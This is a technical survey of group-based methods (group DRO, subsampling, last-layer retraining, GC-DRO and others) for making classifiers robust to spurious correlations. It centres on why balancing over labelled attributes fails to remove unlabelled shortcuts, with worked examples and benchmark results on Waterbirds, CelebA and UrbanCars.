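# Labelled and unlabelled shortcuts: group-based debiasing when a model has several spurious attributes

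## Spurious attributes, groups and the forms of partial annotation

Group-based debiasing methods train classifiers not to depend on misleading cues in the training data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give two examples. Most "butterfly" photographs in the ImageNet dataset also show flowers, and networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens in the X-ray scans of particular hospitals. A *spurious attribute* is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. It becomes a *shortcut* when a model uses it. The *core feature* is the property that determines the label and should drive the prediction. Most debiasing methods need the spurious attribute's value to be recorded for each example, but a dataset can contain several spurious attributes,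 and its developers have usually recorded only some of them.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard example, a dataset called Waterbirds. Its images show birds cut from one set of photographs and pasted onto water or land backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, which makes the background a spurious attribute.

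This correlation also exists in nature, since waterbirds do live near water. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls such correlations world-induced and distinguishes them from sampling-induced ones, which come from how someone collected the data. A photographer's signature that appeared only on the waterbird pictures, for instance, would be a sampling-induced cue. Which property counts as spurious depends on the task. If someone were sorting the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be spurious.

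A *group* is all the examples that share a class label and the same values of the chosen spurious attributes. The Waterbirds training set has two kinds of bird and two backgrounds, which give four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would get 95% of these 4,795 images right but every image in the two small groups wrong. Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over a stated set of groups. With ordinary training and standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group.

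Worst-group accuracy depends on which attributes define the groups. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 of 100 waterbirds on land, and the ten it gets wrong are the only ten without a photographer's signature. The accuracy for this group is 90% when images are grouped by background. Grouping by signature as well puts the ten errors in a group of their own, so the worst-group accuracy is 0% even though the model's predictions are the same. Adding an attribute can lower worst-group accuracy or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, because a group's accuracy is a weighted mean of its subgroups' accuracies.

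### Average loss and worst-group loss

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Write $\ell(\theta;(x,y))$ for the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts the label $y$ of input $x$. ERM picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat L_g(\theta).$$

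In the right-hand form, $n_g$ is the size of group $g$ and $\hat L_g(\theta)$ is its average loss. Each group is weighted in proportion to its size, so waterbirds on land have a weight of 56/4,795, a little over 1%. The objective also doesn't specify which property should drive the prediction. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, ERM tends to rely on the shortcut when the shortcut is easier to learn or less noisy than the core feature.

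*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average over groups with a maximum:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \hat L_g(\theta).$$

To train with this objective, Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for each group. At each step they

1. compute the loss on an example and increase its group's weight exponentially with that loss;
2. rescale the weights so that they sum to one;
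3. update the model by a gradient step in proportion to the group's weight.

Groups on which the model does badly thus come to dominate the updates.

Changing the objective was not enough by itself. A large network can fit its training data perfectly, and once every training loss is near zero, so are the average and the maximum. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour is the label and gender the spurious attribute, ERM and group DRO both reached 41.1% worst-group test accuracy under standard settings. Sagawa and colleagues then raised the penalty on large parameter values a thousandfold, which prevented a perfect fit. Group DRO rose to 86.7%, while ERM, which can still lower the average loss at the small group's expense, reached 37.8%. In a tuned comparison on Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 63.7% to 91.4% but lowered average accuracy from 97.0%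 to 93.5%.

### Subsampling, separate heads and a new last layer

Group DRO and the three methods that follow date from 2019 to 2022. The field began with them, and later researchers build on them and use them as baselines, but they are not necessarily the best current methods.

Group-balanced subsampling (SUBG) changes the training data and leaves the objective alone. As *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) defines it, the developer splits the training set by group, randomly samples every group down to the size of the smallest, and runs ERM on what remains. The smallest of the four Waterbirds groups has 56 images, so SUBG trains on 224 of the 4,795. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that this was often sufficient. (Their table of group sizes swaps the two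 bird classes, but the smallest group is still 56 images.) On the worst Waterbirds group, SUBG reached 89.1% and their own runs of group DRO reached 87.1%, which is within the error bars. Each pass through the data took SUBG about a seventh of the time.

It did worse on MultiNLI (68.9% against 78.0%), a set of sentence pairs in which negation words such as "never" predict the label "contradiction". Few of those pairs contain a negation word. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that discarding most of the data to break such a mild correlation does more harm than good.

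*Domain-independent training* (DI) changes the network's output instead. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, work as follows:

1. They build one shared feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, and put a separate classifier head on it for each value of the attribute.
2. In training, each example updates only the head that matches its attribute value, along with the shared features.
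3. At test time they add up the heads' scores for each class and pick the class with the highest total, $\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_d s(y,d,x)$, where $s(y,d,x)$ is the score that head $d$ gives to class $y$.

Each head trains only on examples with the same value of the attribute, so the attribute cannot help it separate the classes. Summing the heads also removes the need to know the attribute at test time. Wang and colleagues tested the method on small object photographs, having made five of the ten classes 95% colour and the other five 95% greyscale. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 88.5% with ordinary training to 92.0%. Using only the head that matched the test image gave 88.9%, so most of the gain came from combining the heads. On CelebA, showing the rare combinations more often in training worked better than this method.

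*Last-layer retraining*, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting (DFR), starts from an observation about what ERM learns. They trained networks on Waterbirds in the usual way and then tested them on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy went from 73.8% on the normal pictures to 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network that had never seen a bird on the "wrong" background went from 38.4% to 94%. The features for recognising birds were there, and the trouble lay in how much weight the final layer gave to the background. DFR accordingly has two stages:

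1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard the final linear layer, keep everything else fixed, and fit a new final layer on a small set in which every group has the same number of examples.

Kirichenko and colleagues take the balanced set from the validation data, the held-out examples that developers usually use to compare models. For Waterbirds, the set has 532 images. The second stage is only a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

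The methods differ in the attribute labels they need to train a model and to choose among training runs with different settings and stopping points.

| Method | Attribute labels for training | Attribute labels for choosing a model |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | None if the choice goes by average accuracy; validation set if it goes by worst-group accuracy |
| Group DRO | Every training example | Validation set |
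| SUBG | Every training example | Validation set |
| DI | Every training example | Validation set, when the metric gives each attribute value equal weight |
| DFR | None for the features; a small balanced set for the last layer | The same set, half of which first serves to tune the one setting |

The right-hand column matters because attribute labels in the validation set affect which model is selected. Idrissi and colleagues repeated their model selection using average validation accuracy, which needs no attribute labels. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for SUBG. They conclude that attribute labels help mainly in model selection. Methods that infer groups from a model's mistakes are advertised as training without attribute labels, but the versions in this comparison also used a labelled validation set to select models.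 If a shortcut is unlabelled in both the training and validation sets, model selection cannot penalise models that rely on it.

Scores also vary between papers, even for nominally the same method. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' and 85.5% in Idrissi and colleagues'. A debiasing method's gain is therefore meaningful only relative to the ERM result in the same paper.

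### What "partial annotation" can mean

Researchers use "partial annotation" for situations that differ in what the developer knows. In the mildest case, the developer knows the attribute and has labelled it on some examples. The usual remedy is semi-supervised labelling, in which a model learns the attribute from the labelled examples and predicts it for the rest. A group assigned by an algorithm rather than a human is called a *pseudo-group*. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes one semi-supervised method, Spread Spurious Attribute, which estimates groups for the training set from a small annotated sample and then minimises the worst-group loss.

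PG-DRO, by Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, keeps the uncertainty in those predictions. Some backgrounds show both land and water, and a hard label throws that information away. Ghosal and Li train a classifier for the attribute on the labelled examples and use its probabilities as degrees of membership. If it rates the background behind a landbird as 70% land and 30% water, the picture counts 0.7 towards landbirds on land and 0.3 towards landbirds on water. With $\hat Q(x_i)_g$ for the membership of example $i$ in group $g$, and $\tilde n_g = \sum_i \hat Q(x_i)_g$ for the effective size of the group, the objective is

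$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_{i}\hat Q(x_i)_g\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\}.$$

The last term, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced for group DRO, adds more to the loss of smaller groups because networks overfit them more easily. The developer sets the constant $C$. If every membership is 0 or 1, the formula becomes ordinary group DRO.

PG-DRO needed very few labels. Its accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was 91.0% with the whole validation set labelled, 90.3% with 10% of it labelled, and 89.2% with 5%, or about 60 images. On CelebA, it reached 89.4% with 988 labelled faces, while group DRO reached 88.7% with more than 180,000. This is a convincing answer to sparse labels, but the attribute classifier in the main version of the method can only learn an attribute that somebody has already named and labelled on a sample.

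An exact label is not always necessary. In a supplementary experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender labels and instead gave group DRO labels for "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy over the original gender groups was 78.9%, below the 86.7% achieved with the true attribute but far above ERM's 37.8%. Presumably this worked because lipstick correlates closely with gender in celebrity photographs. A background label could not similarly replace a label for a photographer's signature that appears on both land and water backgrounds.

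Semi-supervised labelling does not cover the other two situations. In the first, the developer knows the type of attribute, for instance that objects beside the main subject might mislead the model, but has no labels for it. Researchers can reproduce this case with UrbanCars, a benchmark of car pictures with two spurious attributes, by withholding the labels for one of them. In the second, nobody suspects that the attribute exists. In both situations the attribute is an *unlabelled shortcut*, as opposed to a *labelled shortcut*, whose values the method can use. The developer can edit the cue out of the images or test for it only in the first situation, where its type is known.

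Most research has assumed that attribute labels are available. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, sorted 415 papers published before February 2025. Of those about predictions that depend on an attribute, 246 treated the attribute as known and labelled, 8 as known but unlabelled, and 30 as unknown. Wang and colleagues had raised the unknown case at the end of their 2019 paper, where they asked what happens if researchers fail to identify the undesired correlation and left the question to future work.

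In a real case from medical imaging, classifiers trained to detect a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, used a sign of its treatment as a shortcut. In a pneumothorax, air is trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a tube called a chest drain to let it out. The drain is visible on an X-ray. The classifiers were trained on CXR-14, a large public collection of chest X-rays with labels for diseases but not for treatments. Many of its pneumothorax images show patients who already have a drain, and the classifiers performed much worse on images without one. Diagnosis is most useful for those images, since patients with a drain have already been diagnosed.

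The collection had been in use for some time before Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported the problem in 2019. Someone then had to add drain labels, which exist for only part of the data. In one validation split that has them, 300 of the 504 pneumothorax images show a drain. Sagawa and colleagues cite the 2019 study as one example of a shift that can be represented with groups fixed in advance. Developers can define those groups now, but they could not have done so before someone noticed the drains.

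Group methods are poorly suited to the drain even when it is labelled. No known image in the collection shows a drain without a pneumothorax, so one of the four groups is empty. Ye and colleagues' definition of a spurious correlation would exclude this case, because it requires the attribute to occur with more than one class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* rejects that restriction and counts perfect correlations as spurious too. Under either definition, SUBG would have to cut every group to zero images, the size of the smallest group.

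## Why balancing over the labelled attribute leaves the unlabelled shortcut in place

Balancing can fail even when no group is empty. Take a dataset with two classes of equal size, a labelled attribute $b$ and an unlabelled attribute $c$. In the bird pictures, $b$ could be the background and $c$ a photographer's signature. Each attribute has one value that is typical of each class, and it agrees with the label $y$ when it takes the value typical of that class. Suppose that $b$ and $c$ each agree with $y$ in 95% of examples and are independent given $y$. Within a class, knowing whether $b$ agrees then gives no information about whether $c$ does. The expected counts in 10,000 examples are:

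| | $c$ agrees with $y$ | $c$ disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ agrees with $y$ | 9,025 | 475 | 9,500 |
| $b$ disagrees | 475 | 25 | 500 |

Each row contains two labelled groups, one per class. Group-balanced subsampling cuts all four groups to 250 examples, which leaves 500 in each row. But it samples at random within a group, so 95% of each row still has $c$ in agreement with $y$, or 950 of the remaining 1,000 examples. With $p$ for the original distribution and $q$ for the balanced one,

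$$q(c=y)=\tfrac12\,p(c=y\mid b=y)+\tfrac12\,p(c=y\mid b\neq y)=\tfrac12(0.95)+\tfrac12(0.95)=0.95.$$

Balancing cuts the agreement of $b$ with $y$ from 95% to 50% but leaves the agreement of $c$ with $y$ at 95%. Group DRO can't do better by choosing other group weights, because $c$ agrees with $y$ on 95% of the examples in each of the four groups, and any weighted average of those is also 95%. Last-layer retraining on a set balanced over $(y,b)$ has the same problem.

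We can compare a classifier that uses only $c$ with one that uses only the core feature and is right 90% of the time, whatever the values of $b$ and $c$.

| Classifier | Accuracy in each of the four labelled groups | Accuracy where $c$ disagrees with $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only $c$ | 95% | 0% |
| Reads only the core feature | 90% | 90% |

Worst-group accuracy over the labelled groups is 95% for the shortcut classifier and 90% for the core classifier, so a method that maximises it selects the shortcut classifier. If $c$ also defined the groups, the figures would be 0% and 90%.

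A classifier that uses both $c$ and the core feature does no better than one that uses $c$ alone. In 9.5% of examples (0.95 × 0.10), $c$ is right and the core feature is wrong, while the reverse is true in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). The most accurate rule therefore follows $c$ whenever the two conflict, which is the same as using only $c$. Better optimisation would not help, because the shortcut classifier already has the highest worst-group accuracy achievable with these cues.

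Model selection goes wrong in the same way. A developer who compares training runs by worst labelled-group accuracy on a validation set would discard the run that learned the core feature. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark with two shortcuts, where both training and model selection use labels for only one. Last-layer retraining did far worse there than when it had labels for both.

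The preference depends on $c$ being more reliable than the core feature. If the core classifier were right 97% of the time, it would have the higher worst-group accuracy, although training on the usual loss would still give $c$ some influence because $c$ adds information about the label. Core features can be less reliable than shortcuts when the labels contain errors, as they do by design in Colored MNIST, a standard benchmark. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) uses a version in which the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. A classifier that read every digit correctly would match the recorded label only 75% of the time, while the digit's colour matches it in 80% of training images. ERM's worst-group accuracy was 3.4%. Group DRO, which had labels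 for the colour, reached 73.1%.

### When labels for one attribute help against another

The result changes if $b$ and $c$ tend to disagree with the label on the same examples. Suppose that $c$ agrees with $y$ in 98% of the examples where $b$ does and in 38% of those where $b$ does not. Its overall agreement is still 95% (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.38). After balancing over $(y,b)$, however, it is

$$q(c=y)=\tfrac12(0.98)+\tfrac12(0.38)=0.68.$$

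A classifier that uses only $c$ now scores 98% in two labelled groups and 38% in the other two. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore far below the core classifier's 90%, so the labels for $b$ make the shortcut detectable even though nobody labelled $c$. The lipstick labels used in place of gender labels on CelebA presumably worked in this way.

This protection is incomplete, because $c$ still agrees with $y$ in 68% of the balanced examples. Group DRO could reduce that to 50% by giving 80% of the weight to the groups where $b$ disagrees with $y$. But $b$ would then agree with $y$ in only 20% of the weighted data, and a model could predict $y$ from the opposite of $b$. No weighting of the four groups makes both $b$ and $c$ uninformative about $y$.

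Balancing can also make $c$ agree with $y$ more often. If $c$ agreed with $y$ in every example where $b$ did not, and in 94.7% of the others, balancing would raise its agreement from 95% to 97.4%. Without labels for $c$, the developer cannot tell which of these cases applies.

### Reweighting examples inside each group

The problem lies in the mix of examples inside each labelled group, so a direct repair is to let that mix change during training. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) start from an ideal distribution in which every combination of class and spurious attributes is equally common. They call a partition of the training data clean if each group holds a single combination, in which case some weighting of the groups reproduces the ideal distribution. In an imperfect partition, groups mix several combinations so that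 no weighting reproduces the ideal distribution. Groups defined by $(y,b)$ are imperfect if $c$ is also a shortcut.

A small example has one spurious attribute $S$, a label $Y$ and two groups of equal size. In group 1, every example with $S=1$ has $Y=1$, while those with $S=0$ are split evenly between the labels. In group 2, every example with $S=0$ has $Y=0$, while those with $S=1$ are split evenly. Stopping a model from inferring $Y=1$ from $S=1$ would require giving more weight to the counterexamples in group 2, which have $S=1$ and $Y=0$. Group DRO can only raise the weight of the whole group, which also strengthens the link between $S=0$ and $Y=0$. If group 1 has weight $w$, the probability of $Y=1$ is $0.5+0.5w$ when $S=1$ and $0.5w$ when $S=0$, so the difference is 50 percentage points for every $w$.

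*Group-conditional DRO* (GC-DRO), the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, adds weights for individual examples. DRO methods train against the worst distribution in a chosen collection, called the uncertainty set. For $N$ training examples, of which $n_g$ are in group $g$, GC-DRO uses

$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{q(g)\,q(x,y\mid g):\quad q(g)\le\frac{p(g)}{\alpha},\quad \frac1N\le q(x,y\mid g)\le\frac{1}{\beta n_g}\Big\}.$$

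Here $p(g)$ is the group's share of the training data, and the developer sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 1. No group can receive more than $1/\alpha$ times its original share, and no example more than $1/\beta$ times its original share of the group. The lower bound $1/N$ keeps every example in play and limits how much of a large group can gain weight. Training goes as follows:

1. At every step, sort the groups by a running average of their losses and give the worst groups as much weight as the cap allows.
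2. Multiply each example's group weight by its weight within the group, and update the model on the weighted losses.
3. About once per pass through the data, or when worst-group validation accuracy drops, sort the examples in each group by loss. Raise the weight of those with the highest losses by a factor of $1/\beta$, and reduce the others to a factor of $n_g/N$.

The fraction of a group that gains weight in the last step is $\beta(N-n_g)/(N-\beta n_g)$. (The printed pseudocode has $N-n_g$ in the denominator, but the weights sum to one only with the version in the text.)

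In the example with independent $b$ and $c$, each large group holds 47.5% of the data and each small group 2.5%. With $\beta=0.1$, GC-DRO raises the weight of about 5.5% of a large group and 9.8% of a small one. If the model relies on $c$, its losses are highest on the 5% of each group where $c$ disagrees with $y$. GC-DRO multiplies the weight of all these examples by ten, so they make up 50% of the group's weight and $c$ no longer predicts $y$. The method therefore assumes that the training data contain examples where the unlabelled shortcut fails, that these examples have the highest losses, and that $\beta$ roughly suits their share.

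Zhou and colleagues tested it on three tasks, with both clean and imperfect partitions. On CelebA, they constructed two conflicting groups. In the first, every man has dark hair. The second contains all the blond men, and every woman in it has dark hair. Giving more weight to the second group counters the link between men and dark hair but strengthens the link between women and dark hair. On MultiNLI, they split the negation words into two sets and mixed them across groups similarly. The third task was to classify tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. The spurious attribute is the writer's dialect, as predicted by an automatic classifier, and the imperfect groups are the four dialects, not subdivided by class.

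The table gives accuracy on the worst clean group of the test set, averaged over five runs. Group DRO here is the variant that GC-DRO extends.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, clean groups | GC-DRO, clean groups | Group DRO, imperfect groups | GC-DRO, imperfect groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 46.0% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 75.1% | 77.8% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.8% | 57.3% | 36.2% | 48.4% |

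With imperfect groups, group DRO does little or no better than ERM, and GC-DRO recovers much of the lost worst-group accuracy. GC-DRO also helped when the groups came from automatically clustering the tweets into eight sets, with a worst-group accuracy of 45.1%, against 34.5% for group DRO. GC-DRO lowers average accuracy, though, from 95.9% with ERM to 89.3% on CelebA.

These gains don't show that GC-DRO works when a shortcut has no labels at all. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a dataset with labels for one shortcut but not another, and they chose models and settings by worst-group validation accuracy over the clean groups, which requires labels for the spurious attributes. In the example with $b$ and $c$, those labels would be enough to see that the shortcut classifier scores 0% in some groups.

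### Why worst-case error rates still favour the shortcut

Reweighting within groups has a more basic limitation when the measure of performance is the error rate. Researchers call this the 0-1 loss, because each prediction costs 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, considered the average loss over the fraction $\beta$ of examples on which a classifier does worst. If its average error is $e$, then

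$$\text{error on the worst fraction }\beta=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{e}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The worst fraction includes correct predictions only when there are too few errors to fill it. A classifier with a lower average error rate therefore also has a lower error rate on the worst fraction, unless both classifiers have a 100% error rate there.

This can be applied inside each labelled group, where the shortcut classifier is wrong on 5% of examples and the core classifier on 10%. On the worst 10% of a group, their error rates are 50% and 100%. On the worst 5%, both are 100%. The core classifier does not have a lower error rate at any fraction. The lower bound in GC-DRO breaks the ties, but in favour of the shortcut classifier, because it makes fewer errors.

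Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had proved a similar result for a broader family of methods, which allow any reweighting of the training examples within a set f-divergence of the original distribution. As long as the worst-case error is below 100%, it ranks classifiers exactly as the ordinary error does. Choosing settings by worst-case error therefore gives the same choice as using average accuracy.

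Randomized classifiers are an exception to the ranking result. Zhai and colleagues take five classifiers, each with 90% accuracy, whose errors never coincide, and pick one at random for each prediction. Average accuracy is still 90%, but the expected error on the worst 10% of examples is only 20%, because at least four of the five classifiers get each example right. The ranking result does apply to GC-DRO, which trains a single deterministic network.

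The CelebA figures fit this analysis. GC-DRO's classifier misclassified 10.7% of the test faces and ERM's 4.1%, so an error rate over the worst fraction of all faces would rate ERM's classifier as good or better. But GC-DRO did much better on blond men. Such a gain must come from the loss used in training, limits on which shifts the method considers, or the labels used for model selection.

Training uses a *surrogate loss*, a smooth stand-in for the error rate. The usual one, cross-entropy, also depends on the model's confidence, so it can reverse the ranking. Suppose the shortcut classifier always assigns 95% probability to its answer and the core classifier 90%. The loss on each error is then $-\ln 0.05\approx3.00$ for the shortcut classifier and $-\ln 0.10\approx2.30$ for the core classifier. Over the worst 5% of a group, the core classifier has the lower loss. Over the worst 10%, half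 of the shortcut classifier's predictions are right, so its average loss falls to about 1.52 and it ranks ahead again. The choice of $\beta$ thus determines which cue training favours, and the right choice depends on how often $c$ disagrees with $y$, which the developer doesn't know.

Even with a small $\beta$, a network can reduce its worst losses while still relying on the same cues. If the shortcut classifier lowered its confidence to just above 50%, the loss on each error would fall to only 0.69, but all its decisions would stay the same. Hu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, their family of methods can end up with the decisions that are most accurate on the training distribution. When data is limited, the methods' solutions for the two-class models they analysed also match those of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which is more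 sensitive to outliers.

This sensitivity is a problem when class labels are wrong. In a group with 5% wrong labels, a model that has learned the core feature perfectly will have its highest losses on the mislabelled examples. With $\beta=0.1$, GC-DRO would give them half of the group's weight. Zhou and colleagues don't propose a way to distinguish a mislabelled example from one that breaks a shortcut. Their method is better suited to errors in the group labels, because these only make the partition imperfect.

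Hu and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the shifts. The developer sorts the training data into categories, and the method lets the proportions of the categories change but not the distribution within each one. They tested this with linear models on four datasets. In each dataset, they merged the original classes into broader ones and used the original classes as the categories. They measured the error under the worst allowed change in proportions.

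| Dataset | ERM | Free reweighting of examples | Reweighting by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 35.6% | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Satellite images | 62.1% | 66.2% | 50.5% |
| Letters | 52.1% | 60.1% | 43.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.6% | 23.2% | 19.9% |

Free reweighting did worse than ERM on all four, and reweighting by category did better. But reweighting by category requires the developer to know the relevant categories, and it keeps the mix within each category fixed, when that mix needs to change to address an unlabelled shortcut.

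### Moving examples inside each group

The hierarchical extension of group DRO that Jo, Kim and Chae published in October 2025 restricts shifts by distance. Instead of reweighting the examples in a group, it moves the features that the network passes to its last layer. Let $P_g$ be the training distribution of group $g$, $Q_g$ a shifted version of it, and $\pi_g$ the group's weight. The uncertainty set is

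$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\sum_g \pi_g Q_g:\quad \pi_g\ge0,\quad \sum_g\pi_g=1,\quad W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\varepsilon_g\Big\},\qquad \varepsilon_g=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_\infty$ is, roughly, the furthest that any example has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Changing an example's class label counts as an infinite distance, so the set excludes any distribution that requires such a change. With $\varepsilon=0$, the method reduces to group DRO. The square root gives small groups a larger radius, because a few examples are a poorer guide to what the group looks like in use. In Waterbirds, the radius for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

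The exact worst case is hard to compute, so Jo and colleagues minimise an upper bound on it. If $z(x)$ is the feature vector of input $x$ and $\mathcal L(z',y)$ the loss when the last layer receives $z'$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\pi}\ \sum_g \pi_g\,\mathbb E_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le\varepsilon_g}\mathcal L(z',y)\Big].$$

It is only an upper bound because some $z'$ may not correspond to any real image. Each training step has three parts:

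1. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute its features.
2. Move the features one step in the direction that increases the loss, and pull them back if they are more than $\varepsilon_g$ from where they started.
3. Update the group weights and the network as in group DRO, but with the loss at the moved features.

For small $\varepsilon_g$, this amounts to adding a penalty on how sharply the loss changes with the features.

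To set $\varepsilon$ without shifted test data, Jo and colleagues order the examples in each group by similarity. They hold out the top and bottom fifths in turn as validation sets and keep the value of $\varepsilon$ that gives the best minority-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, one end of the ordering had mostly long-beaked birds and the other mostly short-beaked ones.

They tested the method by changing one minority group between training and testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy over three runs.

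| Dataset | Change to the minority group | Group DRO | Hierarchical group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digits upright in training, rotated by 90° in testing | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterfowl in training, seabirds in testing | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | Blond men without glasses in training, with glasses in testing | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The difference on Colored MNIST is uncertain because group DRO's results there had a standard deviation of 8.2 points. On the unmodified datasets, the hierarchical method outperformed group DRO by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Last-layer retraining, using training data alone, fell to 28.0% on the rotated digits and 50.3% on the men with glasses.

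Rotated digits and new bird species are changes in the core feature, so the CelebA test is the closest to an unlabelled shortcut. No blond man in the modified training set wears glasses, so among men, glasses predict dark hair perfectly. Heatmaps of the image regions behind the predictions showed that group DRO often relied on the face or glasses in images it misclassified. The hierarchical method relied more on the hair. It improved without any training examples of blond men with glasses, whereas GC-DRO would have had no examples in that group to reweight.

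Still, this uncertainty set does not distinguish shortcuts from core features, since it lets the features move in any direction. The ranking result for reweighting does not apply here, but a similar preference for the shortcut classifier can remain. If changing $c$ moved an image's features much further than $\varepsilon_g$, the set would not include that change. The shortcut classifier could then keep its 5% error in every labelled group, and the core classifier would still look worse. The method also needs a group label for every training example.

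The method cannot change an example's class, so a wrong label stays wrong in every distribution it covers. Waterbirds includes three land species labelled as waterbirds, which Jo and colleagues had to correct by hand. The shifted version in the table uses the corrected labels. On the ordinary version, correcting them raised the hierarchical method's worst-group accuracy from 90.8% to 95.1%. With the original labels, it had beaten group DRO by only 0.2 points.

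## How reliance on an unlabelled shortcut is measured

In the examples with $b$ and $c$, the values of $c$ were given, so it was easy to see where a classifier failed. Experiments on trained networks need the same arrangement: the experimenter knows the values of the unlabelled shortcut, but the method does not. The usual design has four steps:

1. Build or find a dataset with at least two spurious attributes, and record the values of all of them.
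2. Give the method labels for some of the attributes and withhold the others.
3. Choose among training runs without using the withheld labels.
4. Use the withheld labels only in the test, to sort the images into groups and compute the accuracy in each.

An ERM model trained on the same data serves as the baseline and shows whether ordinary training uses the withheld attribute. If ordinary training ignores that attribute, a method deserves no credit for ignoring it too. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that earlier evaluations with several attributes lacked this check.

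### UrbanCars and its three gaps

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset of composite photographs, to study several shortcuts at once. Each picture has a car in the centre, a background scene and a smaller co-occurring object to the right of the car. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as vans and pickup trucks, so the car's body type is the core feature. The background is either urban, such as an alley or a crosswalk, or country, such as a forest road. The co-occurring object is also either urban, such as a fire hydrant, stop sign or parking meter, or country, such as a cow, horse or sheep.

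The cars, backgrounds and objects come from three existing photo collections. Li and colleagues discarded background photographs in which a detector found people, cars or any of the co-occurring objects, so that a traffic light already in the background, for example, should not contradict the object recorded for the image. They sorted the 196 car models into urban and country cars, and at least one assignment is odd, since the convertible version of an Aston Martin sports car is classed as a country car and the coupé as an urban one.

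The training set has 4,000 images of each class. The background and the object each agree with the label in 95% of these images, and the two are independent given the label, as $b$ and $c$ were in the first example of the previous section. The table gives the resulting shares and the accuracy of an ERM network, averaged over six training runs.

| Cues that disagree with the label | Share of training set | Training images | ERM accuracy in the test |
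|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.25% | 7,220 | about 99.2% |
| Background only | 4.75% | 380 | 82.3% |
| Object only | 4.75% | 380 | 86.4% |
| Both | 0.25% | 20 | 28.4% |

In the test set, by contrast, all eight combinations of car, background and object are equally common. Li and colleagues compute an *in-distribution accuracy*, $A_{\text{ID}}$, by weighting the test accuracy in each group by the group's share of the training set. It estimates how well the model would do if nothing changed after training. They then measure how far accuracy falls when cues stop agreeing with the label:

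$$\text{background gap}=A_{\text{ID}}-A_b,\qquad \text{object gap}=A_{\text{ID}}-A_c,\qquad \text{joint gap}=A_{\text{ID}}-A_{bc}.$$

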